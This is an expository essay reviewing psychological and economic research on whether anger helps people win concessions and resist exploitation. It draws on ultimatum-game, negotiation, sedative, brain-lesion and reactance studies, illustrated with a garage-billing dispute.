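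The evidence about women is weaker. The theory clearly predicts a positive correlation between attractiveness and anger, but Phillips (2018) reported a correlation of −0.002 between women's ratings of their own attractiveness and their anger. Women who often compared their appearance with other people's were angrier (r = 0.25), which could have more to do with insecurity than with bargaining power. These results come from a conference handout, which is not strong evidence. Some of the theory's supporters concentrate on men. Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The importance of physical strength to human males*, argue that fighting mattered so much to ancestral men that men's attitudes came to depend on how well they could fight.

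If the theory is right, anger mostly protects people who already have some power. A woman who manages 40 delivery vans can cost the garage a large part of its income, so the mechanic has a reason to care if she is angry. A tourist whose car has broken down can't threaten much more than a bad review. The theory also implies that the tourist will feel entitled to less and so be slower to get angry. That would keep her out of fights she would lose, but it would also make the people who are easiest to exploit the least likely to object.

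Powerful people may get angry when nobody has wronged them. Sell and colleagues say that someone who already gets the larger share can be angry if his bargaining power "entitles" him to an even larger one. The fleet manager might be furious about a fair bill because she is used to discounts. So how often someone gets angry may be a better sign of how much power they have than of how badly others treat them.

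Bargaining power can come from more than physical strength. Fessler, Holbrook and Snyder (2012), in *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)*, point out that how dangerous a person is also depends on allies and weapons. In the ultimatum game, the weakest responder can destroy the whole sum as easily as the strongest. Legal help and time can matter too, so a tourist whose sister is a lawyer may be in a better position than a weightlifter who needs his car by noon.

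### A face that looks stronger

If anger works partly by threatening harm, looking strong should help. Sell, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) argued in *The human anger face evolved to enhance cues of strength* that an angry face looks the way it does because it makes the person look stronger. Many researchers had assumed that the expression was an arbitrary signal, and that raised eyebrows would have worked equally well as long as everyone knew what they meant.

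The researchers split the angry expression into seven changes, including a lower brow, a wider nose, a larger chin and thinner lips. For each one, they made a pair of computer-generated faces of a 20-year-old man, one with the change and one with its opposite. They asked 141 students which man looked physically stronger. Most students chose the "angry" version in all seven pairs, with majorities ranging from 71% for thinner lips to 94% for the lowered brow. When the researchers repeated the test with the face of a 60-year-old man, six of the seven changes made him look stronger.

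These pairs exaggerate the effect of getting angry. A real face usually goes from neutral to angry, but the students compared a lowered brow with a raised one, and the raised brow may have made one man look weak. All the faces were also male and European, though women's angry faces may have a similar effect. *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions* reports that more intense expressions of anger made both men and women look more dominant, with no reliable difference between the sexes. But intensity explained only 14% of the variation in how dominant the faces looked, and looking dominant is not quite the same as looking strong.

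In *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, Zhang (2018) thinks an angry face is frightening because it shows both strength and a willingness to use it. Looking strong isn't enough to frighten people. Zhang gives the example of bodybuilders, who make themselves look as strong as possible in front of audiences that aren't afraid of them.

Zhang also uses research on animal fights to suggest why weak people don't constantly pretend to be angry. A weak animal that acts aggressively may scare off other weak animals, but strong ones will attack it. Suppose an animal gains 4 points by scaring off a weak opponent and loses 10 when a strong one beats it. Bluffing is then better than walking away only if more than five in seven opponents are weak. If people are similar, an angry face should make weaker men back off and stronger men more aggressive, but Zhang knew of no study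 that had tested this. If he is right, anger could be dangerous for someone facing a stronger opponent, who may be the person they most need protection from.

The mechanic can also lower his brow and raise his voice when the customer refuses to pay, and if he is twice her size, his anger will probably work better than hers. The theory implies that anger helps angry people in proportion to their power, whether or not they are the victim, and a person who is exploiting someone often has more power than the person they exploit.

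### Depression as a kind of strike

People who can't threaten harm may still have something others need. Hagen and Rosenström think depression evolved partly as a way for such people to bargain. On their account, it works like a strike. A new mother who gets too little help from her family may lose interest in everything, including the baby, and the family then has to do more. They don't mean she chooses this or is pretending. Smith, Rosenström and Hagen (2022), in *Strength is negatively associated with depression*, explain that her withdrawal is convincing because someone whose life was going well would lose too much by withdrawing.

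If strong people tend to bargain with anger and weaker people with depression, strength should protect against depression. It might also help explain why depression is about twice as common in women as in men. Hagen and Rosenström tested this using grip strength measurements from a national health survey of about 4,200 American adults aged 18 to 60. They estimated that strength accounted for 63% of the sex difference in depression. When Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis with the next round of the survey, the estimate fell to 39%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 77%. Combining both rounds gave 48%.

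These percentages depend on separating the effect of strength from the effect of sex, which is difficult because the two are so closely related. In the survey data, a randomly chosen man had a stronger grip than a randomly chosen woman about 96% of the time. Depression might also weaken people's grip, for example by making them try less hard. Smith and colleagues found that leaving out 42 people whose effort seemed doubtful made little difference, but a survey that measures everyone once can't show whether weakness or depression came first.

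The survey didn't ask about conflict or support from others either, so it can't show that depressed people were bargaining or that bargaining got them better treatment. Hagen and Rosenström cite research in which family and friends became less aggressive and more supportive toward depressed people, but acknowledge that people also react badly to depression. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who read about someone in need were more willing to help if she was depressed than if she was only crying. But the participants lost nothing by saying they would help, and a tired relative might respond differently.

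Withdrawal also works only on people who would miss what the depressed person provides. Smith and colleagues accept that it can't resolve a conflict with a legal or financial system, and it wouldn't sway a mechanic who never expects to see the tourist again.

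## Do people give better terms to someone who looks angry?

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) tested whether strangers in an ultimatum game offer more money to someone who looks angry. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people took part online, with 1 dollar to divide. Before making an offer, each proposer watched a clip of the responder and read her demand for either 50% or 70% of the money. The responder was always the same actress, who looked angry in one clip and neutral in the other.

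When the responder demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli conclude that the angry face made her threat to refuse a lower offer more credible. Responders often refuse less than half, so proposers believe a demand for half whatever the responder's expression. A demand for 70% sounds like a bluff, because carrying it out could mean turning down 50 or 60 cents and getting nothing. If the angry face had worked another way, such as by making proposers feel guilty, it should have raised offers in both cases.

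That last step is uncertain. People rarely offer more than the other side asks for, so if most proposers were already offering about half, there was no room for the angry face to raise their offers. Another result supports the argument better. Proposers also offered more when the researchers told them that the angry face belonged to a "typical responder" rather than to their own partner. These proposers had no angry partner to placate, but they had learned something about how likely a low offer was to fail.

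An actress posed the anger, and Reed said the team was surprised that it worked although it was "literally faked". The theory that a temper deters people depends on anger being hard to fake. The actress faked it on request, though most people have had less practice. Her angry face also got better offers only when paired with the greedy demand. When the responder asked for an even split, as someone resisting exploitation often does, an angry face got the same offers as a calm one.

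### Can strangers see who will refuse?

The actress never had to turn down real money, so her experiment can't show whether angry-looking people are more likely to refuse an offer. To find out, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, photographed 131 students in Tilburg with neutral expressions before telling them what game they would play. Each student then received an offer of 5 or 2 euros out of 9. Everyone offered 5 euros accepted, but 20 of the 69 students offered 2 euros refused.

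The researchers showed people in Amsterdam pairs of these photographs, each with one student who had refused 2 euros and one who had accepted. Observers could earn money by picking out the one who had refused. They were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published abstract of *Predictably Angry* describes observers as 10% better than chance, which means about five extra correct answers in every hundred. Other observers watched short silent videos, some of which showed the students acting out anger. They were right only 51.7% of the time, which could easily be luck.

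An ability this weak would be of little use to a proposer. Since 29% of students refused the low offer, a proposer who made it earned about 5 euros on average, while the higher offer guaranteed him 4. The low offer earns him less than the higher one only if the chance of refusal is above 3 in 7, or 43%. Suppose he could guess from faces who would refuse, and was right about 55% of refusers and 55% of accepters. About 33% of the people he marked as likely refusers would refuse, which is below 43%, so a temper this hard to see would not deter him from offering them 2 euros if he cared only about money.

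Observers did better with the seven refusers whom the researchers classed as angriest, picking them out from photographs about 61% of the time. But for most students, the researchers had estimated anger from facial asymmetry, because their software could analyse the faces of only 25 as they saw the low offer. Asymmetry had predicted anger among those 25. The six of them who refused looked angrier than the 19 who accepted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The later published version does report a link between anger and refusal.

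Frank's farmer has a neighbour who has known him for years, so he doesn't have to rely on his resting face. A stranger has to show her anger when the dispute starts, and most bargaining research concerns this kind of anger.

### Anger during a negotiation

*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) reports an experiment that many later studies copied. Van Kleef had 128 students in Amsterdam sell a batch of mobile phones to a buyer who was actually a computer program. Each student could earn up to 760 points, which counted as tickets in a lottery for about 40 dollars, but only sellers who reached an agreement could enter.

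The buyer made the same series of offers to every seller. After three of the six rounds, the seller saw a note about what the buyer planned to offer next. For one group, the notes also included angry remarks such as "this offer makes me really angry", and for another they included happy remarks. A third group saw only the planned offer.

Between the first and last rounds, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the unemotional one and 122 for the happy one. The angry buyer gained 37 points more than the unemotional one. More than half of the gap between the angry and happy buyers arose because sellers conceded less to the happy buyer, who looked easy to satisfy. Studies that compare angry people only with happy ones can make anger look more useful than it is.

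Sellers who faced the angry buyer became angrier, but they still made larger concessions. A second experiment, also reported in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), helps explain why. People used the buyer's emotion to judge how much the buyer would concede. They assumed that an angry buyer was near the limit and that they would have to concede more to get a deal.

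These sellers had little reason to suspect that the buyer was faking anger, because Van Kleef had told them that the buyer didn't know anyone was passing on the notes. A mechanic knows that a customer shouting across the counter wants him to hear her, so he has more reason to wonder whether she is really angry.

Later studies have found a similar but modest effect. In *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) pooled 67 papers with 15,462 participants. Compared with showing no emotion, anger increased concessions by *g* = 0.31 (*g* is a measure of effect size much like *d*). The average person facing anger therefore conceded more than about 62% of the people facing a neutral counterpart did. When the researchers corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, the estimate fell to 0.26.

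Anger worsened people's attitudes toward the angry person by 0.91, about three times the size of its effect on concessions. It also made people want revenge more (*g* = 0.59), although this figure comes from only five comparisons.

Anger can sometimes help both sides by showing that something is wrong. Smith School of Business' *how angry negotiators can do you a favour* describes studies in which people looked for more information when the other side was angry than when it was happy, and found deals that were better for both sides. The angry side still got the larger share of the gain.

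### When anger wins nothing

If people concede because they fear losing the deal, anger shouldn't move someone who doesn't need the deal. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006) found this pattern in *Get mad and get more than even*. In one experiment, they advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion, and the pairs then negotiated face to face. Anger won concessions only from people who had poor alternatives to a deal. A mechanic with a full appointment book can let an angry customer leave, but one who has had no work all week may take 100 off the bill.

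The customer at the garage has a further problem, since the mechanic is holding her car. In *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining*, Van Dijk, van Kleef and colleagues (2008) studied an ultimatum game in which refusing an offer reduced both shares instead of cancelling them. If a refusal cuts each share by a tenth, a responder who refuses a split of 8 and 2 leaves the proposer with 7.2 and herself with 1.8. She can't hurt him much, and her anger suggests that she will be hard to please. They found that responders in such a weak position did worse if they showed anger than if they showed happiness.

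The pooled results are similar. Wang, He and colleagues found that anger had a large effect on concessions from people with little power (*g* = 0.88) and none on concessions from people with a lot of it (−0.03). When the angry person was the weaker party, anger reduced concessions (−0.65). Each figure comes from only two or three studies, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the recalibration theory would predict their direction.

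The effect of anger also depends on whether the other side thinks showing it is acceptable. In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, European American negotiators made larger concessions to angry opponents, but Asian and Asian American negotiators made smaller ones. The difference seems to come from norms about showing anger, because Asian and Asian American participants also conceded more when the researchers presented anger as appropriate. This suggests that justified anger works better, but the evidence is indirect because people can accept a show of anger without thinking the complaint is justified. For example, a mechanic may think customers are entitled to shout about overcharging but be sure that he hasn't overcharged this one.

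Stronger anger isn't always more effective. In two negotiation studies with 396 participants, Adam and Brett (2018), in *Everything in moderation*, found that moderate anger won more than no anger, but more intense anger didn't keep adding to the benefit. Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?* sums up the finding as a warning against too much anger. The finding fits poorly with the idea that anger works by making someone look unable to stop, because extreme rage should then be the most convincing kind.

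### Faked anger and real money

Most of these experiments reveal little about what anger does for the person who shows it. Jang and Bottom's *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* cites a review of 142 studies, 85% of which used an actor or a computer program as one of the negotiators. Only 6% linked participants' pay directly to the result. People may give way just to stop the angry messages if they lose only a few lottery tickets by doing so.

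Jang and Bottom therefore had pairs of real people negotiate over a software contract, with points they could exchange for cash. They told some buyers to act angry and others to stay neutral, and offered a bonus of up to $2.50 to those whom the seller found convincing. The angry buyers got no better terms. However, the analysis covered only 66 pairs, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis. Some buyers also weren't very angry, and 11 of 37 earned no bonus.

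This reluctance may be one reason why fake anger isn't more common. In another of Jang and Bottom's studies, students chose between imaginary negotiations that differed in how many points they earned and what messages they had to send. Judging by their choices, they disliked sending an angry message as much as losing about 27,000 points, although the deal itself was worth only 15,000, and they disliked receiving one as much as losing about 11,000. If people make similar choices outside the laboratory, faking anger is unpleasant even for those who could get away with it.

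People adjust their expressions when it benefits them. Chen, Hopfensitz and colleagues (2019), in *The Strategic Display of Emotions*, had managers assign a task to one of two workers after seeing pictures of both. Workers changed their expressions depending on whether the task was desirable. This helped them, but they could have gained more by doing it more. The study concerned emotional displays in general, so it doesn't show how many people would fake anger in a dispute.

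Jang and Bottom cite Tng and Au, who found that anger wins concessions only if people believe it is sincere. Jang and Bottom themselves found no financial benefit from acting angry when two real people negotiated for real money, and they cite Campagna and colleagues, who found the same. The actress's success with 1-dollar offers may therefore be a poor guide to what a customer could achieve by acting furious about 320.

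### What happens after the concession

An angry person can win a concession but later lose more than it was worth. Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found in *Beyond negotiated outcomes* that people openly conceded to an angry opponent of equal power and then secretly sabotaged them. Those who felt more mistreated by the anger retaliated more. In a second study, people with little power conceded more to a powerful opponent who was angry, but they also retaliated covertly.

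This matters whenever the other side still has work to do. If the mechanic takes 320 off the bill and then has to finish fitting the brakes, the customer can't see how carefully he does it. Jang and Bottom's experiment included a similar stage. After agreeing on a price, sellers privately decided how much to spend on making the software project succeed. Sellers who had seen more anger in the buyer thought the buyer cared less about them, and sellers who thought this spent less. But telling buyers to act angry had no clear effect of this kind, so the buyers who seemed angry may also have annoyed their sellers in other ways.

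Other experiments also found lower trust. In one by Côté, which Wang, He and colleagues included in their pooled data, people rated their trust in an angry person at 4.29 on average, compared with 5.26 for a neutral one. In another, by Yip, they rated the angry person as more selfish, at 5.51 compared with 4.14. Someone who thinks the other side is selfish has a reason to walk out even when a deal would benefit both. Only two negotiations broke down in the first stage of Jang and Bottom's experiment. Both had a buyer who was supposed to act angry, but two cases are too few to prove anything.

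Anger early in a negotiation tends not to hurt the relationship, while anger near the end often does, according to research by David Hunsaker described in NYU Shanghai's *New Study Shows Impact of Anger Expression on Business Negotiations* (2023). People may have time to recover from an early outburst, or a late one may spoil a deal that seemed settled. The customer at the garage can't express her anger early, because she doesn't see the bill until the work is finished.

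Sinaceur and Tiedens recommended caution for a similar reason. *Why you should add a bit of Grrrrr to your negotiations* (2006) quotes their view that anger may be best suited to short, one-off negotiations, because it can put people off dealing with you again. They also warned that showing an emotion can make you feel it. A customer who pretends to be angry may become too angry to notice a reasonable offer.

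This advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that anger protects people by giving them a reputation, because the repeated dealings that build a reputation also give resentment time to do damage. The neighbour who keeps his cattle off the hot-headed farmer's wheat may also stop warning the farmer when he has left his gate open.

### Winning concessions and avoiding exploitation

In most of these experiments, the people who conceded had done nothing wrong. Van Kleef's sellers were trying to earn points, as he had asked them to, and the buyer's notes were just as angry when the seller had been generous. So anger can win concessions from people whether or not they have been unfair.

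People who can refuse an offer may resist pressure from someone who looks angry. In *The value of a smile*, Mussel, Göritz and Hewig (2013) showed responders in an ultimatum game the face of the person making the offer. Responders accepted fewer offers from proposers who looked angry than from those with neutral faces. Looking angry can therefore backfire on someone trying to exploit others, although these responders risked only the money on offer.

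Van Dijk and colleagues came closer to testing whether anger protects people, because one player in their experiments had an advantage to hide. The players divided chips that were worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. If there are 100 chips, worth 2 cents each to the proposer and 1 cent each to the responder, an even split looks fair but gives the proposer 1 dollar and the responder 50 cents. The responder would need 67 chips for both to earn roughly the same amount. A responder who doesn't know what the chips are worth to the proposer can't tell that an even split favors the proposer, even if she angers easily.

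When proposers could only make an offer, fear of rejection could lead them to give in to an angry responder. In another experiment, van Dijk and colleagues also let proposers give the responder false information. Proposers then deceived angry responders into settling for less, and angry responders ended up worse off than happy ones. Anger made proposers expect to give up more if they bargained honestly, but it did not help responders spot a lie. Similarly, a mechanic who expects a customer to get angry about an unnecessary repair might skip it, or he might prepare a better story about why the car needs it.

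The customer may also be able to get the benefits of anger without showing it. Marwan Sinaceur, Margaret Neale and others found that a simple threat won more concessions than anger did (reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012). This makes sense if people give way mainly because they take anger as a sign that the other side might walk out, since a threat makes that risk clearer. The customer could calmly say that she will pay 200 today and take the rest of the bill to the regulator. The mechanic would know exactly what he was risking and have less reason to resent her, but the threat would work only if he believed she would go through with it.

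## Do people with dampened emotions accept worse treatment?

The customer's calm threat only works if she will carry it out, and that may depend on how she feels when the mechanic refuses to give in. Researchers have studied this by dampening people's emotions and then making them unfair offers. *Limbic Justice* (Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues, 2011) used the sedative oxazepam.

Researchers randomly assigned 35 healthy volunteers in Stockholm to take either 20 milligrams of oxazepam (18 people) or a placebo (17 people). An hour later, the volunteers played the responder in an ultimatum game while lying in a brain scanner. They watched 45 film clips, each showing a different person. The person offered half of the money in 15 clips, a fifth in another 15, and nothing was proposed in the rest. The sums ranged from 100 to 500 Swedish crowns, or about 14 to 70 dollars, and the researchers paid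 out the results of three clips picked at random.

Nobody refused an even split. The placebo group refused 37.6% of the unfair offers, while the oxazepam group refused 19.0%. Afterwards, both groups rated the unfair offers about equally unfair and liked the proposers about equally. A customer on the same drug might know that her bill was padded and pay it anyway.

The scans focused on the amygdala, a brain structure that responds to threats and other emotionally important events. In the placebo group, it reacted more strongly to unfair offers than to fair ones, and this reaction was weaker in the oxazepam group. Six people on placebo had both accepted and refused unfair offers in each half of the experiment, and their amygdala was more active when they refused. Gospic and colleagues conclude that the amygdala drives a fast, aggressive kind of refusal.

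The difference in refusals is less certain than the two percentages suggest. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and only in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in the expected direction alone. The oxazepam group also had more men, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.0675). They didn't ask participants how angry they were. Oxazepam reduces anxiety and sometimes causes drowsiness, so some participants may have accepted low offers because they were too relaxed or drowsy to object, rather than because they were less angry.

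A later experiment from Stockholm used almost the same game. In *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, Kopsida, Berrebi and colleagues (2016) gave 68 people either testosterone gel or a placebo gel. The researchers thought testosterone might increase refusals, but the people who received it accepted somewhat more unfair offers than the placebo group. They also described themselves as less aggressive and less anxious. This would fit with aggression driving refusal, but the difference in acceptance could easily be chance (p = 0.138).

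### Calming down without a drug

People can also lower their anger by thinking differently about what provoked it. *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* (Fabiansson and Denson, 2012) tested this with 87 Australian students. Each student gave a short talk about their life goals over a video link, and the supposed student at the other end called the talk boring and a waste of time.

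The researchers had told half of the students beforehand that their partner seemed to be in a bad mood and that they shouldn't take it personally. After the insult, these students spent 20 minutes writing about the talk as an outsider might see it. Psychologists call this reappraisal. The other students wrote about neutral topics, such as the layout of their local supermarket. Everyone then played an ultimatum game with the person who had insulted them and with two strangers.

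The students who had reappraised the insult were less angry during the game. They were also more generous as proposers, offering an average of $3.90 out of $10, compared with $3.41 in the other group. But the two groups did not reliably differ in how many offers they accepted, so lowering people's anger did not appear to make them easier to exploit.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether people can be calm and firm. First, distraction also reduces anger for a while, so no group simply stayed angry. Second, reappraisal changed how students saw the insult, which had nothing to do with the money. Telling yourself that someone is having a bad day makes a rude remark less hurtful, but an offer of 1 dollar out of 10 is still low. Students refused unfair offers from strangers about as often as unfair offers from the person who had insulted them, but they refused fair offers more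 often when these came from the insulter. Fabiansson and Denson suggest that some participants may have followed a rule of refusing unfair offers, in which case their mood would matter less.

They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to write before responding to unfair treatment. After two and a half minutes, those who had written about their feelings punished unfairness more than those who had written about their thoughts or a trip to the grocery store. After only 30 seconds, the topic made no difference. So people may refuse less often when they calm down about the offer itself.

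Meditation may have a similar effect. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* compared 26 Buddhist meditators, who had practised for 9.5 years on average, with 40 people who didn't meditate. When a proposer kept 19 dollars and offered 1, the meditators accepted 54% of the time and the others 28%. When the proposer offered 2 dollars, the figures were 61% and 42%. The groups differed clearly only on these two offers, which were the most lopsided.

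The meditators did not necessarily feel less. *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?* cites research in which people who were better at sensing their own bodies reported more anger at unfair offers. Meditators practise paying attention to their bodies, so we might expect them to refuse more of these offers. *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* suggests that observing bodily feelings without judging them might make people less likely to act on them. If so, a meditator could notice her anger and still accept an unfair offer.

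But researchers can't randomly assign people to nine years of Buddhist practice, and people who take up meditation may already be less inclined to compare themselves with others. Some may even be glad that the proposer gets 19 dollars, in which case their accepting the offer is weak evidence about whether they can stand up for themselves.

### Patients who refuse more

If dampened emotions make people give in, people whose emotions are blunted by brain damage should accept more low offers. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe patients with damage to this region, which is low in the front of the brain, near the midline. These patients feel less guilt, empathy and embarrassment and make terrible decisions. One of them, known as EVR, had been careful and responsible until a tumour operation at 35. Afterwards he lost his job, went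 bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, and had a short relationship with a disreputable partner after his marriage ended. He still did well on nearly all standard tests of intelligence, attention and language.

Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had patients with this damage play the ultimatum game with 22 proposers, who each had $10 to divide. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups.

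This result may still fit the theory that emotion drives refusal, though it seems to be a serious problem for it. Schneider and Koenigs point out that the damage doesn't dampen every emotion, and that the same patients can be unusually irritable, easily frustrated and quick to anger. If they feel little guilt but a lot of anger, we should expect them to refuse often, and the result supports the anger theory. Koenigs and Tranel similarly suggested that the damage impairs people's ability to control their emotional reactions.

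In *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino suspected that the patients might instead care less about money they couldn't see. A person may refuse 2 euros because she is angry or because money promised for the end of the session hardly seems real. They compared seven patients with six people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 14 healthy people. In one version of the game, participants saw the offer on a screen and would get the money later. In another, the proposer also handed them an envelope of cash.

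When the offer was only a number on the screen, the patients again refused more often than the others. When the cash was in front of them, this difference disappeared, and the patients became about 54 percentage points more likely to accept an offer. The offers were just as unfair in both versions, so uncontrolled anger alone can't easily explain why the patients accepted more often when the cash was there.

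The patients also didn't report being angrier than anyone else. Sweating is a common sign of emotional arousal, and healthy people sweated slightly more in response to unfair offers than fair ones, but the patients who took this test did not. In a third version, a computer generated the offers at random, and everyone reported less anger. Healthy people accepted more unfair offers in this version, but the patients refused as often as they had with human proposers. Their refusals seem to have been largely unrelated to their anger.

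The study was small, and the skin test included only five of the patients. People with this kind of damage may also misjudge how angry they are. Still, the study shows that some people refuse an offer because they don't value what they are giving up, rather than to stand up for themselves. A customer who didn't care about getting her car back would be hard to pressure for the same reason.

The long-term users of sedatives and antidepressants whom Fernandes and colleagues tested may be another example. They rejected about 84% of unfair offers and 31% of fair ones, compared with 74% and 10% for unmedicated people. The gap was larger for fair offers, so this doesn't look like greater sensitivity to unfairness. Participants received a 20-euro gift card, apparently regardless of their choices, so refusing may have cost them nothing. The body also gets used to sedatives, so taking them for a year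 or more may affect people differently from the single dose that Gospic and colleagues used.

Patients with ventromedial damage seem to be easy to deceive, though they may be difficult to exploit in an ultimatum game. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Purchase Intent* (Koestner, Hedgcock and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Asp and colleagues that used deceptive advertisements. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely to believe the false claims and to want the products than healthy people or patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex.

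Koestner and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in healthy older people. They showed 28 people aged 62 to 88 advertisements based on real cases that American regulators had judged deceptive, such as one for a diet pill that supposedly absorbed fat from food. Each person saw some advertisements in their deceptive form and some with the false or missing information corrected. Thirteen of the participants had done badly on a gambling task that patients with ventromedial damage also find difficult. In these thirteen, ventromedial activity was less closely related to how much they wanted to buy the products. An earlier study had found that people who did badly on the task were easier to mislead, but these thirteen understood the advertisements as well as the others did and were no more eager to buy. The evidence about credulity therefore comes mainly from the patients.

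If the patients' results are right, the same brain damage can make someone refuse a stingy but honest offer and fall for a dishonest one. Such a patient might angrily reject a mechanic's high but honest quote, then buy a fuel additive because of a false claim that it makes brakes last twice as long.

### Anger or fairness?

Even in people without brain damage, it is hard to tell whether anger causes refusals. People might refuse because they are angry, or because they dislike unfair splits, in which case the anger accompanies the refusal without causing it.

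Researchers can compare these explanations by testing whether anger or perceived unfairness better predicts refusals, but the results conflict. Fabiansson and Denson cite a study by Pillutla and Murnighan in which anger was the better predictor. In the experiment by Moretti and colleagues, however, fairness ratings predicted who would accept, and anger ratings did not reliably improve the prediction. Anger and perceived unfairness are difficult to separate because the offers people find most unfair usually also make them angriest.

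The impunity game separates them better. It is like the ultimatum game, except that the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses. If he offers 2 out of 10 and she refuses, he still has 8 and she has nothing. Refusing doesn't punish him, and it makes the split more unequal, so someone who only wants fair outcomes should accept.

Many people refuse anyway. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* that 30 to 40% of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. About as many refused in a version where the proposer never learned of the refusal. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, 15 participants turned down about 45% of unfair offers. Their anterior insula was active when they did so, as in Sanfey and colleagues' study,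 but this only suggests that they were angry.

So roughly half of ordinary refusals may depend on being able to hurt the proposer or make the outcome more equal, while the rest happen even when refusing only makes the responder poorer. Yamagishi and colleagues explain this much as Frank would. They think anger or moral disgust makes people ignore the immediate consequences, which helps them keep their integrity and a reputation for meaning what they say. The responder in the private game gains no reputation by refusing, but anger would be a weaker commitment if people felt it only when others could see how they responded.

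*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) found that people who refused unfair offers were no more generous or cooperative in other games. What participants said afterwards suggests that they refused to avoid being treated as inferior. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that people refuse only because they want fair outcomes, but it is weaker evidence that anger in particular makes them refuse. Anger is a common response to a slight of this kind, but someone can resent being looked down on and still refuse calmly, out of pride or because she has a principle against accepting insulting deals.

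Some refusals also appear to be deliberate. In *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, people refused some unfair offers in private but refused more when their reputation was at stake. Gospic and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people control their impulses. Participants then accepted more unfair offers while still judging them unfair. If refusal were just an angry impulse, weakening self-control should have led to more refusals. However, *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* found that people with better self-control accepted more unequal splits, as one would expect if refusing were impulsive.

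Gospic and colleagues think a fast emotional reaction and a slower, more deliberate process can each lead to a refusal. This would explain why oxazepam roughly halved refusals instead of eliminating them. It also fits the insulted students, who could still have had reasons to refuse after calming down. On the current evidence, anger is probably one of several causes of refusals, and people who lack it may be less firm but still able to defend themselves.

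### When giving in becomes expensive

In most of these experiments, the people who gave in were better off. The unfair offers in the oxazepam study averaged 46 crowns. If people refused large and small offers at the same rate, each unfair offer earned someone on oxazepam about 37 crowns on average, and someone on placebo about 29. Participants met each proposer only once, so giving in could not hurt them later.

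That changes when people deal with each other again. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* notes that when the same two people play repeated rounds, how often the responder accepts typically influences what the proposer offers next. Suppose a proposer has 10 to divide in each of ten rounds and starts by offering 2. A responder who always accepts earns 20 in total. If she refuses until he switches to even splits of 5, she earns 35 if he switches after three refusals and 25 if he switches after five. After six refusals she only breaks even, and if he never switches she earns nothing.

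A tranquilliser could therefore help the tourist who will never see the mechanic again but hurt the woman who brings her car in every year. It could also hurt her if the mechanic tells other garages that she pays without arguing. But this is an inference from how people behave in repeated games. None of these experiments followed people with dampened emotions long enough to show whether others started to treat them worse.

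Fear offers a rough comparison. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M., and she has lived for decades with almost no fear of things that frighten most people. She has repeatedly been in dangerous encounters, including ones in which people threatened her with a knife and with a gun. A single case can't show how much of this is due to her lack of fear, especially as she lived in a high-crime area. Fear also mostly protects people by keeping them away from danger, whereas anger might help them once someone is already threatening them. But her history suggests that laboratory studies may easily miss the harm of lacking an emotion, because experimenters make sure that nothing very bad can happen.

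## Does anger help people resist manipulation, or does it help the manipulator?

Manipulation works by changing what people believe and want. A customer who has been led to believe her brakes are about to fail sees no reason to refuse new ones. The anger that protects people in an ultimatum game may therefore do nothing for her, or may even help the manipulator.

The argument that anger helps people resist manipulation starts with how they react to pressure. When a mechanic tells a customer that any responsible driver would have wanted the extra work, she may want to refuse just because he is trying to make the decision for her.

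### The urge to do the opposite

Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* sets out its two starting assumptions: people believe they are free to do certain things, and when someone threatens or removes one of these freedoms, they often want it back. Psychologists call this urge reactance. People can feel it even about a freedom they don't much care about.

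Forbidding an option also makes it more attractive. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites research in which age limits made video games more appealing to the young people the limits were meant to protect. It also cites a study which found that when the United States raised its drinking age, the people affected drank more.

To study what reactance consists of, Dillard and Shen (2005) asked people how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated a pushy message made them feel, and had them write down their thoughts after reading it. They concluded that reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, such as arguments against the message. According to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, a later meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this description over competing ones.

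Arguing back is a good defence against manipulation because it means questioning what the manipulator says. If anger comes with counter-arguments, an angry customer might be more likely than a calmer one to ask the mechanic how he knew the brakes were about to fail. But Dillard and Shen's result shows only that anger and counter-arguments tend to occur together, not that the anger produces the arguments.

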